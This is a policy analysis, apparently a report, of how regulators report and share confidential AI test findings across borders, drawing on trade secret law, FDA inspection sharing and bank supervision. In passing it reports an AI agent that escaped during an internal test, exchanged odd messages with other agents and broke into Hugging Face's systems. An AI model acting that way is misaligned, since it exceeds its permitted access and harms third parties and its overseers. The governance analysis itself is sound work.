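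Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. In August, after the incident, OpenAI also asked California to tighten SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). California may therefore obtain information through the lawsuit that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

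*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording allows for both conclusions.

A break-in that compromises a company's servers can reasonably count as serious harm to property, which supports a duty to report it. The Commission's guidance also treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report them. But Fischer and Presta note that the guidance is not binding, and they think the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack. Much depends on how bad the damage is. If an agent got into a company's network, looked around and left, a developer could say that the harm to property was not serious, and might well be right.

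Zhang also notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, so a developer could argue that it has no duty to report on an unreleased model, even one that breaks into another company. The Commission's 2025 guidelines answer this argument by treating a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so that development before launch belongs to the same model. This answer is weaker for models that a company builds only for its own researchers than for models it eventually sells, and the internal models could be among its most capable.

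The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. But it filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

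The AI Office does not have to settle that question before it asks for more information. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August, and by the end of the month, according to Zhang, it had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office asked the two companies about their summer incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, though a request for information is only an early step towards one. Still, unlike California's reporting law, such a request gives the AI Office a way to pursue an event after a developer has decided that it need not be reported.

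### A dangerous result with no incident

Almost none of these duties would cover the finding about Model M. It is neither a serious incident in Europe nor a critical safety incident in California. The October practices have broad definitions but still would not cover it, because the testers had told Model M to attack the network.

Some information about Model M would come out by other routes. Developers that have signed the EU's Code must give the AI Office a model report, including evaluation results, by the time they put a model on the European market. This is probably the strongest existing duty to pass on a test finding, but it does not cover developers that have not signed or models kept inside the company. The report may also arrive only on launch day, although network operators would have liked a month's warning.

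California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they launch a model, and they may redact these to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. Model M might not appear in either, because SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, and Model M's danger is that it helps a person carry one out.

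The Frontier Model Forum's member companies could still warn one another under their 2025 agreement, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how they use it are unclear.

These incident laws bind only developers, so they would not require AISI to tell anyone if it had made the finding instead of the developer.

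Reform proposals mostly address a different gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators. Its seven recommendations include making near misses reportable, covering incidents during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents. Regulators would also have to make sure that the lessons reach the whole industry. To encourage early reports, the brief proposes trying out safe harbours, which are legal promises not to penalise someone for what an honest report reveals.

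These changes would have helped in the Hugging Face case. The brief's case for mandatory near-miss reports is stronger than the Frontier Model Forum's case against them, at least for escapes. The Forum worries that broad duties would produce so many reports that serious cases would be missed, but a short notice in May about odd communications between agents would have taken little effort to write and, in hindsight, would have been useful. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. Few governments are ready to run one. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

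But GovAI's recommendations would leave Model M's result unreported, because its test went exactly as planned.

A reporting duty that covered the result for Model M would need another trigger, such as a score that crosses a danger threshold the developer has already set. Many frontier developers publish such thresholds in their safety policies, so regulators would not have to invent them. But developers could respond by raising their thresholds or testing less thoroughly, since they would not have to report capabilities they never measured. These reports would also be harder to share than most incident reports. An account of an escape can be useful without explaining how to repeat it, but a foreign regulator could not check the result for Model M without the hazardous detail.

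## Can a regulator lawfully give a company's trade secrets to a foreign regulator?

A regulator can sometimes lawfully give a company's trade secrets to a foreign regulator, but usually only if the company agrees or a statute allows it. No reporting law requires the institute that tested Model M to send its file abroad. If the institute wants to send the file anyway, its lawyers first have to identify which parts are the developer's trade secrets.

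### What counts as a trade secret

Most countries use nearly the same test for a trade secret, which comes from Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Under the text that Taiwan's intellectual property office (TIPO) publishes, the information must have commercial value, its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it, and people in the relevant field must not generally know it or be able to get it readily.

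The EU adopted this test in *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Protection was markedly uneven before the directive, according to *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026). WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that member states may protect secrets more strongly than the directive requires. The main American definition, in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, differs more in wording than in substance.

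Commercial value is the difficult condition for test findings to meet. Disclosing Model M's result would embarrass its developer and might frighten investors, but that harm doesn't show that the result is valuable because it is secret. A rival that learned Model M can break into networks would gain little it could use in its own product. The developer would have a better argument in Europe, because a recital to the directive treats information as valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests.

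| Layer of the file | Could it be the developer's trade secret? |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Probably not, though the developer may have a contract that keeps it confidential |
| Scores | A weak case before launch, when they show rivals how far the developer has got, and weaker afterwards |
| Test method | Usually not; if it is anyone's secret, it is the institute's or its contractor's |
| Elicitation | Yes, if the developer supplied the technique; probably not if the testers found it |
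| Transcripts and any working exploit | In part: they may show the model's hidden reasoning, or a flaw in some other company's software |
| Internals | Yes, the clearest case |

Trade secret law does not always protect the most dangerous parts of the file. An exploit that the testers discovered may be nobody's trade secret, in which case an institute would need other grounds, such as national security, to withhold it.

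TRIPS also has a special rule that governments must protect test data they require companies to submit, except where disclosure is necessary to protect the public. But the rule, which Open Casebook's *Legal framework* reproduces, covers only the approval of drugs and farm chemicals, so AI developers have to rely on the general test.

### Can a government's own result be the company's secret?

If the institute tests Model M as an ordinary customer after launch, the developer has little claim to the result. The EU directive treats independent discovery as lawful. It also allows anyone to test a product that is on sale, or that they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty to limit what they learn. American law also generally permits reverse engineering. The model's terms of service might still restrict what a customer can publish.

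A month before launch, the institute has Model M only because the developer has given it access. At that stage, their agreement matters more than the definition of a trade secret. If the institute promised to keep its results confidential, it has to do so even if a court would not consider them trade secrets.

American public records law complicates this. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". A federal agency does not count as a person, so a score that the American testing centre worked out itself is hard to fit under the exemption unless it would reveal something the developer supplied.

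Congress has filled this gap for some kinds of research. A law on metal-casting research, *15 USC 5308*, protects results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had a company supplied them. A similar provision, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also extends the criminal law on officials' disclosures to results from joint projects. The general statute on cooperative research between companies and federal laboratories also has a five-year rule. If the American centre tests models under agreements of that kind, it could keep Model M's scores secret for years even though it produced them itself.

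### What officials may not reveal

FOIA exemptions only allow an agency to refuse a request, but the US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for an official to reveal confidential business information without legal authority. The official can face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Act covers much more than trade secrets, including what officials learn by examining or investigating a company. As written, that could include an evaluator's own findings.

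The Trade Secrets Act does not apply to disclosures "authorized by law". In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorize a disclosure, as long as Congress gave the agency power to issue the regulation. A memorandum of understanding between two testing institutes probably cannot authorize one.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court broadened Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. Lower courts had long required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Court rejected that test. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. The Court left open whether that assurance is essential, so an AI developer would be safer getting it in writing before handing anything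 over. Since 2016, agencies that withhold information have also had to show that they can foresee harm from releasing it, and judges have disagreed about what this adds.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has several exemptions that might cover Model M's file. Section 41 covers information that someone else gave the government in confidence, so it fits the developer's documents better than AISI's scores. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release is likely to harm someone's commercial interests, whoever produced it. But under section 43 officials must weigh the public interest in release, which could be considerable for a model that can break into company networks. Separate exemptions protect national security and information that foreign governments supplied in confidence.

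### Safe at home, exposed abroad

Each country's public records law applies to the documents its agencies hold, including those from abroad. So when the institute sends Model M's file to another government, the file loses the protection of the sender's law and has only whatever protection the recipient's law provides.

Exemption 4 has no public interest test, so a requester cannot get information that qualifies as confidential by showing that the public needs it. The EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, also protects commercial interests, but not when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The regulation covers papers the AI Office receives from other governments, because the office is part of the European Commission. A journalist who is refused a company's file in the United States might therefore be able to get it from the AI Office.

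Sending a file abroad can also weaken its protection at home. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, once generally treated foreign officials as members of the public, and any record it properly disclosed to one member of the public became available to everyone (Federal Register, 1995). Under its current regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, confidential information does not become available to everyone when the FDA shares it with foreign counterparts.

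People are already using these laws to seek records about AI testing. In September 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the government's voluntary testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The agencies agreed that month to produce documents, but the White House cyber office later declined to release key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it lets the American centre pass results to allies.

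### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Of the AI laws discussed so far, only the EU AI Act explicitly allows regulators to send company secrets to foreign regulators. The EU trade secrets directive does not prevent this, because its first chapter, *Subject matter and scope*, does not affect the rules under which public authorities may disclose information that businesses have given them. For AI, those rules are in *Article 78* of the Act.

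The article binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else helping to apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. They must also protect inspections, legal proceedings, national security and classified information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion could make safety work harder, since an old finding may become useful again when a second model shows the same flaw.

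The European Commission's *Recital 167* presents these duties as a basis for trust between authorities. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours secrecy in practice and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The post quotes a safeguard under which confidentiality must not hinder enforcement, but those words are not in the article. The nearest equivalent is the duty to protect the Act's "effective implementation", which is vaguer and appears in a list of things to keep confidential.

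Before disclosing information that they received in confidence from one another, European authorities must in some cases consult the national authority that supplied it. This duty is narrower than it first appears:

- Officials consult the authority, and the company has no right to be asked.
- They have to consult, but the article does not require them to obtain consent. It is therefore weaker than originator control, a rule that whoever receives information may pass it on only with the consent of whoever supplied it.
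- The sentence goes on to mention high-risk systems used by police, border and asylum authorities, and disclosures that would endanger security. On one reading, the whole duty applies only in those cases, which would exclude an ordinary finding about a general-purpose model.

The clause on foreign regulators allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where this is necessary and consistent with international agreements. They must first conclude a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection, but the clause does not require the company's consent.

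Suppose Model M's developer gave the AI Office its test results, and the office wanted to send them to Japan. It would need such an arrangement to send anything confidential. It might be able to send a warning without confidential details even if it had no arrangement, because another paragraph preserves whatever rights authorities already have to exchange information and spread warnings across borders. But that paragraph doesn't give them any new powers, and a warning that included the developer's secrets would probably still need the arrangement.

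Britain's AISI may not count as a "regulatory authority", because it neither enforces rules nor investigates breaches of them (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Looking Ahead*). The same doubt applies to the American testing centre. The EU could interpret the phrase broadly, or sign an arrangement with a government department that does regulate, but it would be safer to settle the question before sending any files.

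### Does any such arrangement exist for AI?

A regulator apparently cannot lawfully give a company's trade secrets to a foreign regulator. The EU's 2024 arrangement with Singapore comes closest to allowing this, but *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), the announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), does not mention trade secrets or any guarantee of confidentiality.

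In May 2026 the EU and Japan committed to conclude a cooperation arrangement that would include AI safety, according to the EU-Japan Centre. The same month they signed an arrangement on exchanging information about illegal online content, according to MIC's *Signing of a Cooperation Arrangement with the Directorate-General for Communications Networks* (2026). So the Commission department that houses the AI Office has recent experience of writing such arrangements with Japan.

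Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues suggested in March 2025 that AISI and the AI Office start with a memorandum of understanding on making their evaluation results comparable. Under their proposal, the two bodies would share methods, interpretations and incident reports, but keep any work involving proprietary information separate. This was cautious advice for two young institutions, and it would exclude most of the Model M file from sharing.

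Britain has signed newer agreements with Australia and Canada. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes plans to share information on emerging capabilities and testing practice. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These agreements make officials more willing to share, but a memorandum of understanding does not normally override a contract with a developer.

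### How drug regulators solved it

The closest working precedent is the sharing of medicine-factory inspection reports between American and European regulators. Their inspectors often visited the same plants, sometimes within a short time of each other, and each side could have saved money by relying on the other's reports. For years the Europeans sent the FDA full reports, while the FDA sent back redacted ones. *Another Brick in the Wall* (Schwartz, 2017) explains that the redacted reports were of limited use to European regulators who had to decide whether to act against an American plant. A foreign regulator that received only the conclusion about Model M would be in much the same position.

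The imbalance arose because American law bars FDA staff from revealing trade secrets about manufacturing methods, and inspection reports are full of them. NovaMedica (2016) reports that Dara Corrigan, a senior FDA official, complained that the Justice Department, the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission had more freedom to share.

Congress had in fact created a way round the problem in 2012. Under the statute, now section 379 of Title 21 of the US Code, the FDA may give trade secrets to a foreign government in these steps:

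1. The head of the FDA personally certifies that the foreign government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets.
2. The foreign government promises in writing not to disclose the information unless the company gives written permission or the US declares a relevant public health emergency.
3. For inspection reports, the foreign government must also have the power to get the information by other means, and must use it only for civil regulation.
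4. Outside inspections, the FDA may share trade secrets to support an investigation or warn of the need for one, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug will probably cause serious harm or death.

The statute also lets the FDA refuse to release certain drug information that foreign agencies supplied in confidence. This protection lasts for the period set in the written agreement or, if the agreement sets none, for up to 36 months. Ordinary exemptions still apply after that. Congress and the courts can demand the material at any time.

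The FDA took five years to use its new power with the EU. Schwartz presumes that it had been unwilling or unable to make the certification. In August 2017 the FDA, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency signed two commitments. The European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) announced that European regulators could now receive full reports.

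The FDA's promise is stronger than the European one. The FDA promises not to publish European information without written permission from its owner or a statement from the Europeans that it is no longer confidential. European officials promise confidentiality only as far as the exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001 allow, as the EU's Court of Justice interprets them. If someone requests a document, they will rely on those exceptions "in good faith", but they cannot guarantee that it will stay confidential. The FDA accepted this, so a certification of "demonstrated ability" evidently does not require a perfect guarantee.

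Each side must also tell the other if a court or legislature tries to obtain the information. European bodies may pass American trade secrets to a member state only if that state has its own arrangement with the FDA, and must promptly tell the FDA when they do. Neither document creates legal rights or obligations. The main incentive to comply is the fear of losing further cooperation, which both documents warn a public disclosure could seriously jeopardise.

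The FDA may send foreign regulators ordinary confidential commercial information without asking the company, if this serves public health and the recipient has promised secrecy. To send trade secrets about manufacturing methods, it still needs the company's express written permission unless the 2012 statute applies. As an exception, visiting foreign scientists who take part in a joint review or training may see trade secrets on FDA premises, provided the FDA keeps physical control of the documents and the scientists sign a confidentiality commitment and have no disqualifying financial interest. An AI institute could use a similar rule to let a foreign evaluator read Model M's transcripts without sending a copy abroad.

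The arrangement changed how the agencies worked, but slowly. *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reported that the FDA had to sign with each EU country before it could receive unredacted reports. *EU, US Commit To Sharing Full Inspection Reports* (Pink Sheet, 2017) records that the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of eight of the 28 member states by November 2017. The FDA had recognised all of them by July 2019. In May 2019, the FDA's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Foreign Governments* (2019) set out which officials could approve individual disclosures or a series of them. Recognition does not show how many duplicate inspections the agencies avoided, so the savings are harder to judge than the legal progress.

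If Congress copied the inspection rule for AI, US regulators could probably send Model M's secrets to the EU's AI Office but not to AISI, the closer US partner in testing. The rule requires that the recipient be able to obtain the information by other means. The AI Office would probably meet this condition because it can demand information from developers. AISI would not, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The rule for dangerous drugs would be a better one to copy, since it depends on the danger and not on the recipient's powers.

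### Consent, waivers or a statute

Asking the company for permission is the easiest method, and the American and British institutes have already jointly tested unreleased models with developers' agreement. But the company decides after it has seen the result, so it has good reason to share a reassuring finding and to delay sharing Model M's. A month leaves little room for delay. The company's own government may also object, as the White House did in September.

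With a waiver in the testing agreement, the company decides whether to allow sharing before the test, when nobody knows whether the results will be bad. The agreement could list which governments may receive findings, which layers each may receive, and when. For Model M, it might allow the conclusion and scores to go to every government in the testing network at once, but limit elicitation techniques to governments that have promised in writing to protect them.

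Competition authorities use such waivers routinely. A company that needs both US and EU authorities to approve a merger will usually let them discuss its file, because it wants the two reviews to finish together. AI developers have less reason to sign because they do not need AISI's approval to launch. A developer that dislikes the clause can refuse it or offer a weaker version of the model. Developers would find it harder to refuse a group of institutes that all asked for the same clause than a single institute.

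Even a perfect waiver covers only the developer's own secrets. It does not bind a contractor that helped build the test, make an exploit safe to send, or stop someone from requesting the file under the recipient's public records law.

A statute can deal with more of these problems at once. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (*22 USC 6744*) exempts companies' confidential information from FOIA but allows disclosure to the convention's international secretariat. Statutes also permit bank supervisors to share information across borders. Under a law of this kind, a developer could not veto a warning just because it was embarrassing, and officials would know that sharing it was not a crime.

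But legislation is slow, and the drug regulators' five-year delay shows that an agency with the power to share may not use it. A law could also lead developers to hand over less to AISI and the American centre, since both still test by agreement. A waiver is therefore the better choice for them in the short term. The AI Office, by contrast, already has a statute and can demand information. It lacks a confidentiality arrangement with another government, but it could negotiate one without waiting for new legislation.

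## How do bank supervisors share confidential findings across borders?

American bank supervisors can send a bank's secrets to a foreign counterpart without asking the bank. Congress gave them this power in 1991, and no government that tests AI models has a comparable one in regular use. Most of what the supervisors send is confidential supervisory information, which is what a supervisor learns or writes when examining a bank. The law restricts both sides from disclosing it.

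In the United States, most bank supervision is done by three federal agencies, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their examiners read loan files and internal risk reports, question managers, and tell the bank what it needs to fix. The resulting file resembles the one on Model M because both contain a company's secrets and a government's opinion of the company.

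### What a bank may not reveal about itself

The Fed's definition of confidential supervisory information, in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, covers whatever the Fed creates or obtains in supervising or investigating a bank, and anything derived from it. If the bank's board discusses an examiner's criticism, that part of the minutes is confidential too. The definition excludes documents that the bank wrote for its own business purposes and still holds, provided they don't reveal the supervisor's views. So a bank can be free to show its own copy of a business plan to anyone, even though the copy in the supervisor's files is confidential.

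Supervisors also give each bank a rating, known as CAMELS after the six things it measures, including capital, management and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand). The bank may not disclose its rating except in very limited circumstances, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*. This applies even to good ratings. If healthy banks could advertise theirs, depositors would soon infer that the banks that kept quiet had poor ones.

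The Fed treats all this information as its own property, even when someone else holds it. A bank may show it to its directors, staff, affiliates, lawyers and auditors, and to contractors who promise in writing to protect it. The bank needs the Fed's permission for most other disclosures. A bank that receives a subpoena for the information must tell the Fed, and must refuse to hand it over unless the Fed agrees or a federal court orders disclosure after giving the Fed a chance to object.

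The OCC (2026) gives two main reasons for secrecy. Examiners and banks need to speak candidly to each other, and bad news could drive away customers and even cause a bank run. Even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors withdraw their money at once, so publishing a warning that a bank may fail can cause that failure. Publishing an AI finding doesn't make it true in this way. Publishing the conclusion about Model M might attract attackers or frighten investors, but it wouldn't make the model any better at hacking. An AI institute that wants secrecy therefore has to rely more on the need for candour.

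US bank supervisors can also withhold examination material from public records requests, including their own conclusions, under Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act. The American AI testing centre has no such exemption.

### From an examiner to a supervisor in London

Suppose Fed examiners find that an American bank has badly underestimated how fast its depositors could withdraw their money. The bank has a subsidiary in London, which the Bank of England supervises. The subsidiary might need cash from its parent in a crisis, so the Bank of England would want to know about the finding.

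Section 3109 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Cooperation with foreign supervisors*, lets the Fed share confidential findings with foreign supervisors. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so an official who shares a finding under it does not risk committing a crime. The Fed must decide that disclosure is appropriate and will not prejudice U.S. interests. It must also obtain, "to the extent necessary", the foreign supervisor's agreement to keep the information confidential as far as its law allows. The Fed's own regulation, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Disclosure of supervisory information to foreign supervisors*, adds that the disclosure must serve bank supervision or regulation.

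This standard is much easier to meet than the one for American drug regulators, whose chief must certify that the foreign government can protect trade secrets. But section 3109 only permits sharing, so the Fed can choose not to share findings with British supervisors.

Supervisors usually record their promises in a memorandum of understanding. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, published a model for these agreements in 2001. The model covers what information the two sides will share about banks that operate in both countries, how one may inspect offices in the other's territory, and how each will protect the information it receives. It relies on a statute that already allows the sharing, so AI institutes could copy the model and still be unable to send a file.

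Suppose the Bank of England wants to warn the Dutch central bank, because the same American bank has a branch in Amsterdam. Bank supervisors practise originator control, so the Bank of England has to ask the Fed first. The Fed's regulation requires written permission from its General Counsel, and the Basel Committee, in its core principles, asks supervisors everywhere to follow much the same practice. They should use what they receive only for supervision, resist outside demands for it, and tell the sender promptly if the law forces them to disclose it.

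The rule makes supervisors more willing to share, because they keep some control over where a finding goes. It can also delay a warning. Dutch supervisors would have to wait for an answer from their American counterparts, even if British supervisors could already see that the Dutch were in danger.

Since 2006, US law has let agencies refuse public records requests for findings that foreign supervisors send them, provided the foreign supervisor first states in writing that publication would violate the laws that apply to it. The agency still can't withhold the information from an authorised committee of Congress, or defy a court order in a case that the US government has brought.

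### Legal advice and privilege

The most useful documents in a bank's file may include its lawyers' advice about what went wrong. A company that shows such advice to an outsider ordinarily risks losing legal privilege, the right to keep the advice out of court. Under that rule, a bank would have to choose between helping its supervisor and protecting itself against lawsuits.

Congress largely resolved this dilemma in section 1828(x) of Title 12, under which giving privileged information to a supervisor does not waive the privilege against anyone else. The section's opening words, quoted in Mondaq's *Dodd Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*, cover submissions to federal, state and foreign banking authorities. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* describes a companion provision for information that one federal agency transfers to another.

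The companion provision covers transfers within the US government, and the summary does not mention foreign authorities. If supervisors in London needed the lawyers' advice, it would probably be safer for the bank to give it to them directly. Even then, an American statute cannot control how an English court treats the document.

AI developers have no equivalent protection designed for model testing. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, a developer's lawyers may write the frankest account of what happened, but they would have good reason to advise against giving it to a testing institute, especially if someone was about to sue.

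### The European test of equivalent secrecy

Under Article 55 of the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, EU authorities may agree to exchange information with supervisors outside the EU only if professional secrecy there is at least equivalent to the EU's own. They may share only for supervisory purposes. If the information came from another member state, the authority that supplied it must expressly agree to its release.

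A foreign regime's confidentiality rules can count as equivalent to the EU's without being identical. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, looks at what the regime treats as confidential, whether its staff have a duty of secrecy, and how it limits the use and onward disclosure of information. Its published assessments save each national supervisor from repeating the work.

The EU AI Act has no such list of approved recipients, and Article 78 requires "adequate" confidentiality rather than equivalence. The AI Office could borrow the European Banking Authority's method without waiting for a complaint or a crisis. It would have to add a check on computer security, because a foreign institute might be bound by excellent secrecy laws and still be unable to store a working exploit securely.

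### Supervisory colleges

Agreements between pairs of supervisors become unwieldy when a bank operates in thirty countries. The supervisors of a large international bank therefore meet in a college, a standing group dedicated to that bank. The home supervisor, from the country where the bank has its headquarters, chairs the college. The host supervisors come from the other countries where the bank does business.

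Colleges became much more common after the 2008 financial crisis, when G20 leaders called for every major cross-border bank to have one. The Basel Committee published principles for them in 2010 and revised them in 2014. A college often has a small core of the supervisors with the most at stake and a wider group that gets less detail. Members compare their views of the bank's risks, may divide up examination work, and prepare for a crisis. Each supervisor normally keeps its own legal responsibility and can disagree with the others. In the EU, members must also try to reach joint decisions on how much capital the bank needs.

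The record of cross-border supervision before 2008 was discouraging. In 1987, supervisors formed a college for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had spread its business across dozens of countries so that no single supervisor had a full view. Authorities did not close the bank until July 1991, after auditors had uncovered enormous fraud. Congress passed section 3109 that December as part of its response.

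The 2008 collapse of Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank, is in some ways more worrying. Its supervisors knew each other well and had shared information for years. A Basel Committee working group reported in 2010 that the Belgian and Dutch authorities had nonetheless assessed the situation differently, and each felt a need to protect stability at home. The governments eventually split the bank along national lines.

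Katia D'Hulster of the World Bank explained in 2011 why sharing can fail when a bank weakens, which is when it matters most. While the bank is healthy, its home and host supervisors have little to lose by being open. As it weakens, the home supervisor may fear that hosts will lock up the money held by local subsidiaries, which would make the parent's position worse. Hosts would want the news early so that they could lock up that money in time. Regular meetings of a supervisory college can't remove this conflict.

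Colleges have probably improved supervision since then, though the evidence is thin. The Basel Committee reviewed them in 2015 and 2017 and found better cooperation but continuing legal limits on what members could share. In these reviews, supervisors were largely assessing their own work. The effect on bank safety is also hard to isolate because governments introduced tougher capital rules at around the same time. A study by Thorsten Beck, Consuelo Silva-Buston and Wolf Wagner found that countries cooperate more when their banking systems are closely linked, and less when the countries differ greatly. If so, simply comparing banks that have colleges with banks that don't would reveal little about what colleges achieve.

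### How the secrets got out

The best-known leak of confidential supervisory information was domestic. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs banker who had been an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there. He used them in work for a bank he had once helped supervise. Goldman discovered the documents, dismissed him and reported the leak.

Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Fed in 2016. The Fed said Goldman staff had also used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win business. The banker and his former colleague each pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of government property and received probation.

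AI institutes face the same risk because their staff often come from AI companies and may return to them, but the institutes are much less able to punish a leak. The Fed could fine Goldman because it supervised the bank, while Britain's AISI has no power to fine a developer that obtains a rival's test results. AISI could stop working with that developer, but this would mostly reduce AISI's own access to models.

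Supervisors can also lose information when they are hacked. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed officials' emails, some of which contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back on what they sent the OCC electronically. Both banks had a legal duty to cooperate with examiners, so their response is a fairly strong warning for institutes that rely on voluntary access.

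In a joint release in July 2026, the three federal agencies described stricter procedures for highly sensitive material (FDIC, 2026). Examiners may read it at the bank instead of copying it onto government systems. The agencies also promised to tell banks about a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours, unless legal restrictions apply. Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that this promise is unenforceable, while a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours.

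### What secrecy hid at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew about $42 billion in a day. The Fed's review, published that April, revealed that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, roughly three times as many as similar banks. The public had not known about these warnings, which included criticism of the bank's governance and its planning for a loss of deposits.

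Publishing the warnings might have saved the bank, but it might equally have started the run sooner. Keeping them secret did not prevent the run. Depositors fled after the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise capital, and its public accounts already showed that its investments had lost a great deal of value.

In its review, the Fed put much of the blame on its own supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but failed to make the bank fix them fast enough. Confidentiality made this failure harder for outsiders to notice. Sharing the warnings with more supervisors would have helped only if one of them had been willing and able to act.

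The bank's collapse also hit its British subsidiary, and within days the Bank of England arranged the subsidiary's sale to HSBC for £1. To judge how urgently to prepare, a foreign supervisor would have needed to know not just that there were 31 warnings, but which ones concerned cash and deposits, how serious they were, and whether the bank was fixing them. Similarly, a regulator abroad needs to know more about Model M than that a test went badly.

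### American rules are loosening

US agencies are reconsidering how much of this secrecy they need. In January 2026, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said the Fed was reviewing its confidentiality rules, aiming to help banks coordinate against fraud and to reduce the potential for supervisory abuse, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). In June, Senator Bill Hagerty urged the agencies to reform the rules, although he called confidentiality a useful part of supervision (*Hagerty Letter on Confidential Supervisory Information CSI 6.23.26*, 2026).

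Proposals published by the FDIC on 30 June and the OCC in August would let banks share confidential supervisory information with more people without asking first, including some service providers and potential merger partners. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes the proposals as potentially the biggest update to the two agencies' disclosure rules in decades. The comment periods for both closed on 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

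Several details of the OCC's plan would be useful in an AI agreement:

- Conditions stay attached to the information whoever holds it, and someone who gets it without authority may not copy it or pass it on.
- The OCC can order a recipient who misuses information to stop using it and return or destroy it.
- A trade association or other non-profit may collect information from several banks for up to three months, in order to combine it and remove the names.
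- The OCC would generally release records after 25 years in response to a public records request, unless it had good cause to withhold them.

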